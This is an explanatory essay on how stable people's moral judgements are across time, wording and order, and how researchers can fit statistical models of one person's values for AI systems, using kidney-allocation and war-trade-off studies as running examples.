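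People are no more consistent about other life-and-death dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people in Britain and the United States six stories in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories seem less familiar. About half of the ratings changed. Most changes were small, but 14% of ratings (8% to 20%, depending on the story) crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the scale.

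These reversals were spread across many participants. A little over half reversed at least one judgement, but only about one in 20 reversed three or more. A researcher therefore couldn't solve the problem by removing a few unreliable people.

The correlation between first and second ratings of these dilemmas was 0.66, within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in earlier studies of other moral questionnaires. So the dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable, even though they deliberately set one moral concern against another. Rehren (2020) made a direct comparison in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* and also found that judgements about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on morality in general. If so, researchers can't avoid instability by asking people about general statements instead of cases.

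### Has the person changed, or only the answer?

Two people's answers can be equally unstable for different reasons. One person may weigh the features the same way every day but waver over close decisions, while the other may care most about dependents on Monday and waiting time on Thursday. Response stability can't distinguish these cases, so Keswani and colleagues added a second measure, model stability.

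They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. Then they took the models from two sessions, had both predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions matched. Two models will sometimes match by luck, so the measure corrects for this:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

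For example, suppose the models for Monday and Thursday agree on 85% of the pairs, and each picks Patient A half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. It would be 1 if the models always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

A model fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, though. Two models of a person who hasn't changed will still disagree on some pairs, and they will disagree more if the person's answers are noisy. This may largely explain why people with unstable answers tended to have unstable models (correlation 0.65). Models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of real change because imprecision would be the same whatever the gap. That correlation was only −0.12, so if people's weights drifted over these two weeks, they didn't drift far on average.

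Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants at the median of each measure:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers | 55 | 153 |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant, not unstable by some absolute standard.

The groups seemed to change in different ways. People with stable answers relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. People with unstable answers but stable models considered many features throughout, and their weights changed little. They look like people who waver over close decisions. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and their models' weights kept changing. They also answered faster than the people who were unstable only in their answers, so some of them may not have been thinking very hard.

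The evidence that this last group's weights kept changing is weaker than it appears. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the amount of change, but they measured change as a running total, which can't fall. That total would rise with the session number in any group whose models weren't identical every time.

People with unstable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though this model made more mistakes in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no model can predict a random choice. But for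 people who were unstable on both measures, networks trained on a single session usually did worse the later the answers they were tested on, which suggests that some of the change built up over time.

### Did people have reasons for changing?

If a participant changes her answer because she has learned what dialysis is like, or noticed that she was ignoring people without children, her new answer is closer to a considered judgement than her old one. Keswani and colleagues call such changes legitimate and distinguish them from changes caused by tiredness, inattention or bias.

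Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of legitimate change by inviting their participants back a third time. If people reverse a judgement because they have found a good reason, the new judgement should last. But among the 241 people who returned and passed the attention check, the odds of reversing a judgement between the second and third sessions were almost five times as high if the person had already reversed it between the first and second. People with no firm view about a case would go back and forth in this way.

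About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one story after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change their ratings. These results aren't conclusive, because people often don't know why they changed their minds, and one of the tests was unreliable in this sample. But together they make it unlikely that reasons explain most of the changes over a week or two.

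The participants had little reason to change their answers, however, since nobody gave them new information or arguments between sessions. In the kidney interviews, some people changed their minds when an interviewer asked for their reasons. The two findings are compatible, because people can revise their moral judgements in response to reasons and also change their answers without any.

Some people may not have had a view to begin with. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many answers were close to random when surveys asked the same people the same political questions months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that training data for chatbots contain many non-attitudes. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same short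 greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same response twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and the remaining one looked like a real preference that hadn't settled yet.

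The distinction is useful because a researcher should discard a non-attitude but keep a constructed preference, which is still some evidence of what the person cares about. A better question might bring out more of it. However, the scores alone don't show the difference, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to tell the two apart largely by content, assuming that nobody has real preferences about a greeting. Content doesn't help much with kidney patients, because the harder pair in the table gives everybody something to care about.

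### Which answer should count?

Suppose a woman gives a lot of weight to dependents in the first session and none in the fifth. An AI system meant to follow her values could use her earlier answers, her later ones or an average.

If she has come to think that favouring parents is unfair, the system should follow the later answers. An average would give dependents half their original weight, a policy she has never held. If she was tired by the fifth session and looked only at waiting time, the earlier answers are better evidence. If her weights never changed and the difference is noise, the best estimate uses all her answers, because the errors partly cancel. And if she is still working out what she thinks, Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her more cases and waiting for her preferences to settle.

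A researcher can't tell from people's choices whether they are tiring or learning. The people with stable answers in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Tired people do this to save effort, but people who are new to a decision may also start with a complicated approach and simplify it as they learn what matters to them. Response times don't help much either, since people speed up both when they are bored and when they have had practice.

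Weak evidence suggests that these people had not decided the other features were irrelevant. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings of people with stable answers matched their choices least well, apparently because they rated more features as influential than their choices reflected. If they had concluded that those features didn't matter, they would presumably have rated them lower. But the difference was barely significant, and it didn't appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

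A better-designed study could separate some of these explanations. Tiredness should wear off by the next session two days later, whereas a change of mind should last. Researchers could therefore compare answers at the end of one session with answers at the start of the next. Boredom with the whole study would be harder to detect, because it might not wear off. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving people arguments against some of their judgements between sessions. If people changed those judgements more than their other ones, and the changes lasted, the arguments would be the likely cause.

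Dropping people who answer inconsistently can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how differently each person rated similar requests in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale itself may explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, researchers who keep only consistent people would be adopting the views of a stricter group.

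People can also give the same answer each time because of the same mistake. If someone wrongly believes that hospitals put the sickest patients on the waiting list first, he may choose the patient with the longer wait every time and get a perfect score for consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about raters who each understand "helpful" differently but stick to their own meaning. Repeating a question in the same words also can't show whether the wording influenced the answer.

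The most direct solution is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Keswani and colleagues recommend pointing out inconsistencies and collecting people's reasons along with their choices. This lets the person, rather than the researcher, decide which answer was the mistake. However, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research showing that people regard leaders who change a moral position as hypocritical, and a participant who fears the same criticism may invent a reason to defend one of the answers. The interviewer should therefore make clear that changing one's mind is fine, and let people say that neither answer seems right or that they can't choose.

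## Telling irrelevant influences from morally relevant context

A survey could ask which of two patients should get the only available kidney, or which of them should go without it. The questions are equivalent, so a woman who answers "Patient A" to both has contradicted herself, and the wording may be the cause. Suppose instead that she says A should get the kidney, then learns that A ignored his doctor's warnings for years, and switches to Patient B. Her answer has changed too, but she can point to a fact about the patient that she thinks matters.

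Researchers should correct for the effect of the wording, which she would reject as an influence on her judgement. Also correcting for the effect of the ignored warnings would discard evidence of what she values.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a judgement reliable if it responds only to factors that people endorse as morally relevant. The review acknowledges that calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim, though some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of moral theories. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) gives the example of hearing a case described in a Scottish accent.

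Other factors are harder to classify. One dilemma asks whether someone must shoot one captive to save the others. In an experiment that Demaree-Cotton discusses, 53% of non-philosophers thought that a man called Jim was morally obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought so when the dilemma was about "you". Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is irrelevant who the person is, which would make the gap a sign of unreliable judgement. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know a lot about their own motives, abilities and how they would cope afterwards, but know none of this about Jim. Both philosophers accept the percentages, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

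If the aim is to learn a person's own considered values, an interviewer can show the woman her two answers, as with repeated questions, and ask whether the difference between the versions should matter. She may say that it shouldn't and choose the answer she stands by. Or she may explain that "go without" made her imagine someone dying within days, while "get the kidney" did not. In that case the two versions were not equivalent for her, and the researchers should have stated how urgently each patient needed the transplant.

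Asking her only to explain one of her answers would be less useful, because people can find reasons for a judgement whatever caused it. The forum review describes a 2005 experiment that used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at the word "often". The participants then read about Dan, a student representative who "often picks" discussion topics that appeal to both students and professors. About a third judged him morally suspect, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something. Probably nobody would defend the claim that the word "often" makes Dan's behaviour worse.

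Her opinion about what matters could also depend on how the interviewer phrases the question. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* provides some reassuring evidence, describing a study in which the framing of a scenario did not affect people's judgements about which of its properties were morally relevant.

### Testing two wordings on separate samples

Researchers can find out whether wording matters by dividing people at random into two groups and giving each group one version. Suppose 100 people read each wording, and 60% approve of giving the kidney to Patient A under one wording but 45% under the other. The standard error of the difference is

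√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 15-point gap, from about 1 point to 29. So the wording probably has some effect, but the effect could be trivial or very large. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would require about 750 people per wording.

Small tests also distort the published record. With 100 people per wording, a gap has to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 9 points, only about one test in four would reach that threshold, and all of those would overestimate the gap. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published studies can make an influence look much stronger than it is.

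The gap between two groups doesn't show how many people the wording affects, either, because some people may change their answers in opposite directions and cancel each other out. If 60% of one group and 45% of the other give a particular answer, anywhere from 15% to 95% of people could answer differently under the two wordings. Demaree-Cotton treated gaps like this as the share of people who would change their answer. Averaging over 30 significant effects, she concluded that about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, rightly reject this inference, since the gap sets only a minimum for the number of people who change. On the other hand, Demaree-Cotton left out comparisons that found no significant effect, which makes judgements look less stable than they are.

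Researchers have to show both versions of a question to the same people to count how many change their answers. They also need a comparison group that sees one version twice, because many people change their answers even when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of influence by giving each person both versions. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

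### The order of the cases

Many experiments on order effects use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. In one study in Demaree-Cotton's survey, 94% of people found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they judged Switch first, but only 78% did when they had just judged Footbridge. Order made no significant difference to judgements of Footbridge, where 46% found pushing the man acceptable in one order and 48% in the other.

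Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that this pattern is general. An action that people normally accept seems worse to them right after one they reject, while their judgements of actions they normally reject hardly change. In their experiment, the share of people who said the trolley should not be diverted rose from 32% to 68% when the less acceptable cases came first. Each order had only 25 participants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. But the forum review found the same pattern across studies and concluded that the effect was probably real despite some publication bias. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes order effects in moral decisions as widespread, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found them even among professional philosophers.

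An order effect may reflect reasoning rather than error. Someone who has just refused to kill one person to save five may notice that Switch also involves killing one to save five, and conclude that diverting the trolley is wrong too. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions through this kind of consistency reasoning. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a critique of their view, points out that they rely on just three papers, all about order effects.

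One could test their explanation by letting people revise their first answer after seeing the second case. If the people who judged Switch first then became as strict as the others, the order would only have determined who could compare the cases before answering. If the two groups still disagreed, they would be reaching different verdicts from the same information, which would be hard to defend.

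### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known experiment on wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% preferred it.

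McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Where different people read each version, *d* was 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results look symmetrical. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of people approve of an action under one wording, about 69% approve under the other when *d* is 0.50, and about 59% when it is 0.22.

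More than four-fifths of these results came from the original disease problem or modified versions of it, so they are weaker evidence about other moral questions. The original also asks which programme people "favor", not which is morally right, so Demaree-Cotton excluded it from her survey. The forum review excluded it too, on the grounds that people probably go wrong by not working out what the options imply. Results varied a lot between studies, so researchers can't assume that rewording a kidney question will move answers by 9 points or any other fixed amount.

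Critics also doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" may leave a reader wondering whether some of the other 400 could survive too. The forum review cites research in which apparently equivalent wordings changed people's estimates of probabilities, and other research, outside ethics, in which framing effects disappeared once the problem was described more fully. If readers imagine different facts under each wording, their values may be consistent even though their answers differ.

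Researchers can therefore reduce the problem by writing better cases. *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions* criticises standard dilemmas for describing how five people could be saved at the expense of one, but not how the one could be saved at the expense of the five. *Moral judgment reloaded* reports that the word "kill" pushes people towards doing nothing, while "save" pushes them towards acting. Its dilemmas use both words in the description and neither in the question. A kidney survey could similarly describe what will happen to each patient with and without the transplant.

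Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely changes which judgement people make, it may change how strongly they hold it. Counting yes and no answers would miss this effect, but it matters for estimating how much weight a person gives to each consideration.

### Disgust, foreign languages and real decisions

Psychologists once seemed to have strong evidence that disgust at a bad smell or a dirty room could make people judge others more harshly. Researchers call this disgust incidental because it has nothing to do with the case being judged. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Landy and Goodwin combined all the experiments they could find, published or not. The average effect was small (*d* = 0.11) and disappeared (*d* = −0.01) when they accounted for publication bias. The forum review also cast doubt on the effect, reporting that several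 direct replications had failed and that many experiments had not made people feel disgusted.

When a disgusting experience does affect people's moral judgements, disgust may not be the emotion responsible. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) describes it as still unclear whether these effects replicate. Researchers running a kidney survey have much more reason to worry about how they word the questions than about how the room smells.

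The language in which people read a dilemma has a small effect on their judgements in some cases. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found this for Footbridge but not for Switch. A later meta-analysis, summarised in *Beyond Trolleyology*, also found an effect only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, and that effect was very small.

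It isn't obvious which language gives the better evidence. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls people's emotional response. Geipel and colleagues found that it dulled emotions in both dilemmas, but that this didn't explain the difference in judgements. They suggest people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language, which would make answers in the native language more representative of their values. But *Thinking in a Non-native Language* describes research in which bilingual people were less susceptible to framing in their second language. Some people may also misunderstand the case, and Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, conclude that proficiency and comprehension matter. A survey in several languages should at least check that everyone has understood the facts.

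Differences between invented and real decisions are harder to interpret, because the stakes change and people are choosing what to do, not judging what someone ought to do. Demaree-Cotton notes that questions about choices and preferences seem to produce larger framing effects than questions about what is morally right, so findings about one kind of question may not apply to the other.

*Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports that pictures of disgusted faces affected people's honesty when money was at stake about as much as they had affected judgements of imaginary harm in earlier work. This is weak evidence that imaginary cases are realistic, because it doesn't show whether someone who condemns lying in a survey would refuse to lie for money.

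If people decide differently in real life than in a survey, either decision may be the better evidence of their values. People sometimes do what they believe is wrong, but a doctor who abandons a rule after explaining it to a dying patient may have understood something the survey left out.

### Evidence that people weigh values consistently

The best evidence that people have values a researcher could infer, even if wording and order can change their answers, comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022). *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports the war experiment that Choi and colleagues cite. American participants read about a country that was certain to win a war. It could end the war sooner by bombing civilians, and the more civilians it killed, the fewer soldiers would die. Participants said what was morally right in 21 scenarios,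 which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers contradicted one another. A simplified example shows what counts as a contradiction. Suppose a woman answers two questions about how many people should survive:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's question | 3 million civilians, 2 million soldiers | 2 million civilians, 4 million soldiers | Option 1 |
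| Tuesday's question | 4 million civilians, 2 million soldiers | 2 million civilians, 3 million soldiers | Option 2 |

Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they are inconsistent. On Monday she chose to save 3 million civilians and 2 million soldiers rather than 2 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. The option she rejected is better than saving 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, which is what she chose on Tuesday. So she must think Monday's choice is better than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she rejected saving 4 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, which is better than Monday's choice, so she must also think Tuesday's choice is better than Monday's.

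The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones that run through several questions. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* explains that a person's choices satisfy GARP if and only if she could have made them by scoring every outcome with some well-behaved function and picking the one with the highest score.

In the version of the war where neither side's victims were willing participants, 71% of people never violated GARP. People answering at random would typically have committed 61 violations, and the maximum was 152. Anyone who always spares every civilian satisfies GARP automatically, so the people who chose compromises are a better test. Of these, 59% had no violations and 92% had seven or fewer. *For Love or Reward?* found high consistency outside war too, with about 90% of people satisfying GARP when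 deciding how much to give to a parent or a stranger.

Guzmán and colleagues also changed a fact that they expected people to find morally relevant. Everyone judged the 21 scenarios a second time, after reading either that the civilians had supported the war or that the soldiers had volunteered. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when both were unwilling. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Most people's answers changed in the direction we would expect if they thought consent mattered, and most stayed consistent within each version, a pattern that researchers would miss if they treated every change between versions as noise.

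The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that an emotional prohibition on killing innocent people can't be weighed against other values. He later replied that his theory does allow compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that the theory doesn't explain how those compromises could be so consistent. Researchers can use people's judgements without resolving this dispute, which is about how the mind produces them.

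Consistency is a modest standard, though. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, even a worm chooses its food as if it were maximising utility. If the word "sacrificed" made everyone more protective of civilians in all 21 scenarios, their answers would still satisfy GARP. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes, and Guzmán and colleagues think that people construct their weights for the situation in front of them. So people can weigh civilians against soldiers consistently today and still use different weights with different wording or in another week, which makes the results compatible with the evidence on framing.

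### The particularist objection

Moral particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, deny that any fixed set of principles determines what is right in every case. A consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. People usually think that having children strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, but they might not if the patient has abused those children. If particularists are right, researchers cannot list every relevant feature in advance and treat everything else as an irrelevant influence.

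However, researchers don't need a complete list to sort the differences between two versions of a case. They only need a judgement about whether a particular difference matters in that case, and particularists think people can make such judgements. Particularism also doesn't make most of the influences in this section morally relevant, because it is a view about the facts of a case, and the order in which a survey presents two patients is not a fact about either of them.

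The objection is more serious for a model that has to judge new cases. One could add exceptions, such as counting dependents unless the patient has abused them, but a particularist will reply that the exceptions never end. In the war experiment, two numbers were enough to describe the average answers to 21 scenarios, but the weight on civilians changed when the soldiers were volunteers. No one could have predicted the size of that change from the original answers. It is reasonable to conclude that a model can work well for the kinds of case it has covered, and that an AI system should ask people when a new kind of fact comes up.

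### Remedies and their costs

Randomising the order and wording is easy and prevents one arbitrary choice from pushing everybody's answers in the same direction. But each person still sees a particular version, so the influence remains in that person's answers as noise. Randomising therefore does more to protect an estimate of public opinion than a model of one individual.

Averaging each person's answers over several versions reduces this noise but requires asking more questions. It makes sense if nobody can say which version is better. If one version is misleading, the average will be partly misleading too, and it is better to rewrite the case. Averaging over a morally relevant difference is worse still. In the war experiment, averaging the weights for volunteer soldiers and for civilians who supported the war gives about 0.65, which is wrong for both wars.

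When a difference does matter, researchers can add it to the model as another feature, as Guzmán and colleagues did with willingness. Every extra feature requires more questions, especially if it changes the importance of the others. The information must also be available when the AI system makes a decision, so a model that depends on whether patients followed medical advice is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know.

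Showing people both versions side by side lets them notice the discrepancy and resolve it themselves, but it can also change their views without clearly making them more accurate. Barak Corren et al. (2016) studied pairs of dilemmas in which people usually distinguish between intended harm and harm that is a side effect. When participants considered the two dilemmas together, they abandoned this distinction. Some favoured acting in both and others rejected acting in both, so the comparison made people more consistent but could also polarise them.

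Side-by-side comparison can even reverse a ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who judged two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw both acts together, they reversed the ranking, perhaps because the numbers were easier to compare. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found that people gave more priority to a treatment's effectiveness over quality of life when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other. People who choose between two kidney patients on a screen may therefore apply different priorities from a doctor who meets the patients one at a time. A researcher who finds a reversal should ask people which judgement they endorse instead of assuming that the comparison corrected a mistake.

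If people's answers to a case depend on the wording and they can't say which answer they stand by, it is better to mark the case as unresolved than to discard it. Discarding it avoids training a system on answers that may only reflect the wording. But wording and order probably matter most where people find the decision difficult, so discarding these cases removes many of the conflicts between values that the research was meant to study. Marking them as unresolved lets researchers keep them without the system treating the model's prediction as the person's view.

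## Fitting a model of one person's values

No survey can cover every pair of patients that a hospital might have to choose between. Researchers therefore use a person's answers about some pairs to predict her answers about the rest. They usually assume that she gives each patient a score and tends to choose the one with the higher score. The scores depend on how much weight she gives to each feature of a patient, and these weights serve as an estimate of her values.

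### From scores to choices

In the simplest version, patient A's score is a weighted sum of A's features:

*u*(A) = *w*₁*x*₁(A) + *w*₂*x*₂(A) + …

Here *x*₁(A) is the amount of the first feature that A has, such as decades of life gained from the transplant, and *w*₁ is the weight of each unit. The second feature might be the number of dependents. Patient B's score *u*(B) uses the same weights with B's features.

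In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a way to turn scores into probabilities. They gave each option a positive strength *s*, and made the chance of choosing A equal to A's share of the total, *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). If each strength is e^*u*, where e is about 2.718, dividing the top and bottom by *s*(A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))).

This is the logistic model. Only the difference between the scores matters, so any feature on which the patients are equal cancels out. Rearranging the formula shows what the weights mean:

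ln(P(A) / P(B)) = *u*(A) − *u*(B).

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Each extra unit of a feature adds that feature's weight to the log odds.

The same formula follows from a simple explanation of why people choose inconsistently. Suppose a person's impression of each patient is the patient's score plus a random error, and she picks whichever patient seems better at that moment. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, 2025) note that errors from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, produce exactly the logistic model. Errors from an ordinary bell curve produce the probit model, which makes very similar predictions.

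Someone who scores patients isn't necessarily a utilitarian. Keswani and colleagues point out in their work on active learning that the features that determine the scores can include things a utilitarian would ignore, such as a patient's past misbehaviour.

### One decade of life against one dependent

Suppose a woman's weights are 0.8 per decade of life gained and 0.5 per dependent. The first patient would gain one more decade than the second, but the second has one more dependent. The first patient's score is therefore higher by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the woman chooses the first patient with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%.

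Dividing one weight by the other gives the trade-off. One decade is worth 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 dependents to her, so she leans towards the patient with the extra decade if the other has one more dependent, and towards the other patient if they have two more.

Researchers work backwards from answers to weights. If the only difference between two patients were that one stood to gain a decade more, this woman would choose that patient 69% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.8, so the decade has a weight of 0.8. Giving the other patient a dependent lowers the figure to 57% and the log-odds to about 0.3, so the dependent must have a weight of 0.5. Nobody answers the same two questions often enough to measure such percentages precisely, so researchers ask about many different pairs and use a computer to find the weights that would make the whole set of answers most probable.

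Doubling both weights, to 1.6 and 1.0, leaves one decade worth 1.6 dependents, but it raises the difference in scores to 0.6 and the probability of choosing the first patient to 65%. The doubled weights could mean that the woman cares twice as much about both features, or that she cares as much as before but answers more consistently.

Her choices can't show whether she feels strongly or answers carefully. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a formula that multiplies the scores by a separate number, α. When α is 0, a person chooses at random, and as α grows, she chooses the option with the higher score more reliably. Values of 0.8 and 0.5 with an α of 2 therefore predict the same choices as values of 1.6 and 1.0 with an α of 1. Repeating the questions doesn't help. If she favours the first patient in this pair 86% of the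 time, the fitted weights will be about 4.8 and 3.0, but either explanation could still be true.

This does no harm when a system only needs to predict which patient she favours, but it matters when researchers compare people. Suppose Ana's fitted weights are 0.8 per decade and 0.5 per dependent, and Ben's are 2 and 4. A decade is then worth 1.6 dependents to Ana and half a dependent to Ben. Averaging their weights gives 1.4 and 2.25, which makes a decade worth about 0.6 dependents, close to Ben's view. Ben has more influence on the result because his weights are larger, which may only mean that he was less tired when he answered. The same problem arises when researchers combine answers with other evidence that has a different amount of noise.

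If a person's answers fit some set of weights perfectly, doubling those weights always makes the answers more probable, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. Researchers avoid this by penalising large weights, which amounts to assuming in advance that nobody is perfectly consistent.

Response times provide some additional evidence. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a logistic model to answers from the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. They examined 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans, leaving out any that took more than two minutes. People took longer when the model gave the two options nearly equal chances, as expected if close scores make a decision hard. Kim and colleagues suggest using speed to estimate how far apart two scores are, although a careless person also answers quickly.

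### Borrowing strength from other people

One visitor to the Moral Machine gives too few answers to determine the 18 weights in the model used by Kim and colleagues. A hierarchical model addresses this by estimating everyone's weights together. It assumes that people's weights are scattered around a group average, and uses the data to estimate both that average and how widely people differ.

It also learns which views go together. If people who give a high weight to infants usually give a high weight to pregnant women, a visitor's answers about infants help predict her answers about pregnant women.

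Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. Its predictions improved as they increased the size of the group from 4 people to 128. A model that treated each person separately did not improve, since its estimates for one person didn't use anyone else's answers. The hierarchical model also predicted better than one that gave everyone the same weights, so eight answers were enough to capture some differences between people.

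The amount of borrowing depends on how much a person's own answers reveal. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the hierarchical estimate as a weighted average of the person's own data and the population mean. For a single weight, the share that goes to her own data is roughly

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight across people and σ is the standard error of the estimate based on her answers alone.

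Suppose the average weight per dependent is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across people. One woman thinks dependents shouldn't count at all, and her answers alone give an estimate of 0. The table shows how a hierarchical model would estimate her weight, assuming a standard error of 0.6 after ten answers.

| Answers from her | Standard error | Share for her own data | Estimated weight per dependent |
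|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.10 |

After ten answers, the model would get some of her choices wrong. For example, one patient might have three more dependents, while a second would gain one more decade of life, with a weight of 0.8 per decade. Their estimated scores are 1.2 and 0.8, so the model favours the first patient, but she would choose the second. After 160 answers, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and the model favours the second patient too.

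Pulling estimates towards the average makes them more accurate overall, because most people whose first ten answers look like hers do care somewhat about dependents and happened to answer unusually. But it makes the estimates worse for people with rare views, because their estimates then mostly reflect what other people think. These are also the people whose values a system is already most likely to get wrong.

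Reporting the uncertainty would help. After ten answers, the 95% range for her weight runs from about −0.13 to 0.93, which includes zero. A system that used the whole range would not rule out her actual view, and could ask her another question about dependents.

The estimate also depends on how the model assumes values are distributed across the group. If two thirds of people give each dependent a weight of 0.75 and the other third give it none, the average is 0.5, which nobody holds. A model that assumes a single bell curve would pull everyone's estimate towards that average. One that allows for two clusters could instead move this woman's estimate towards zero, but only if the smaller cluster has enough people for the model to detect it.

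Before they have much data, researchers also make an assumption about how much people differ. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains that assuming less variation pulls each person's estimate more strongly towards the group mean, and that this effect fades as the person answers more questions. The results of a survey with ten questions per person are therefore sensitive to this assumption, which few readers will check.

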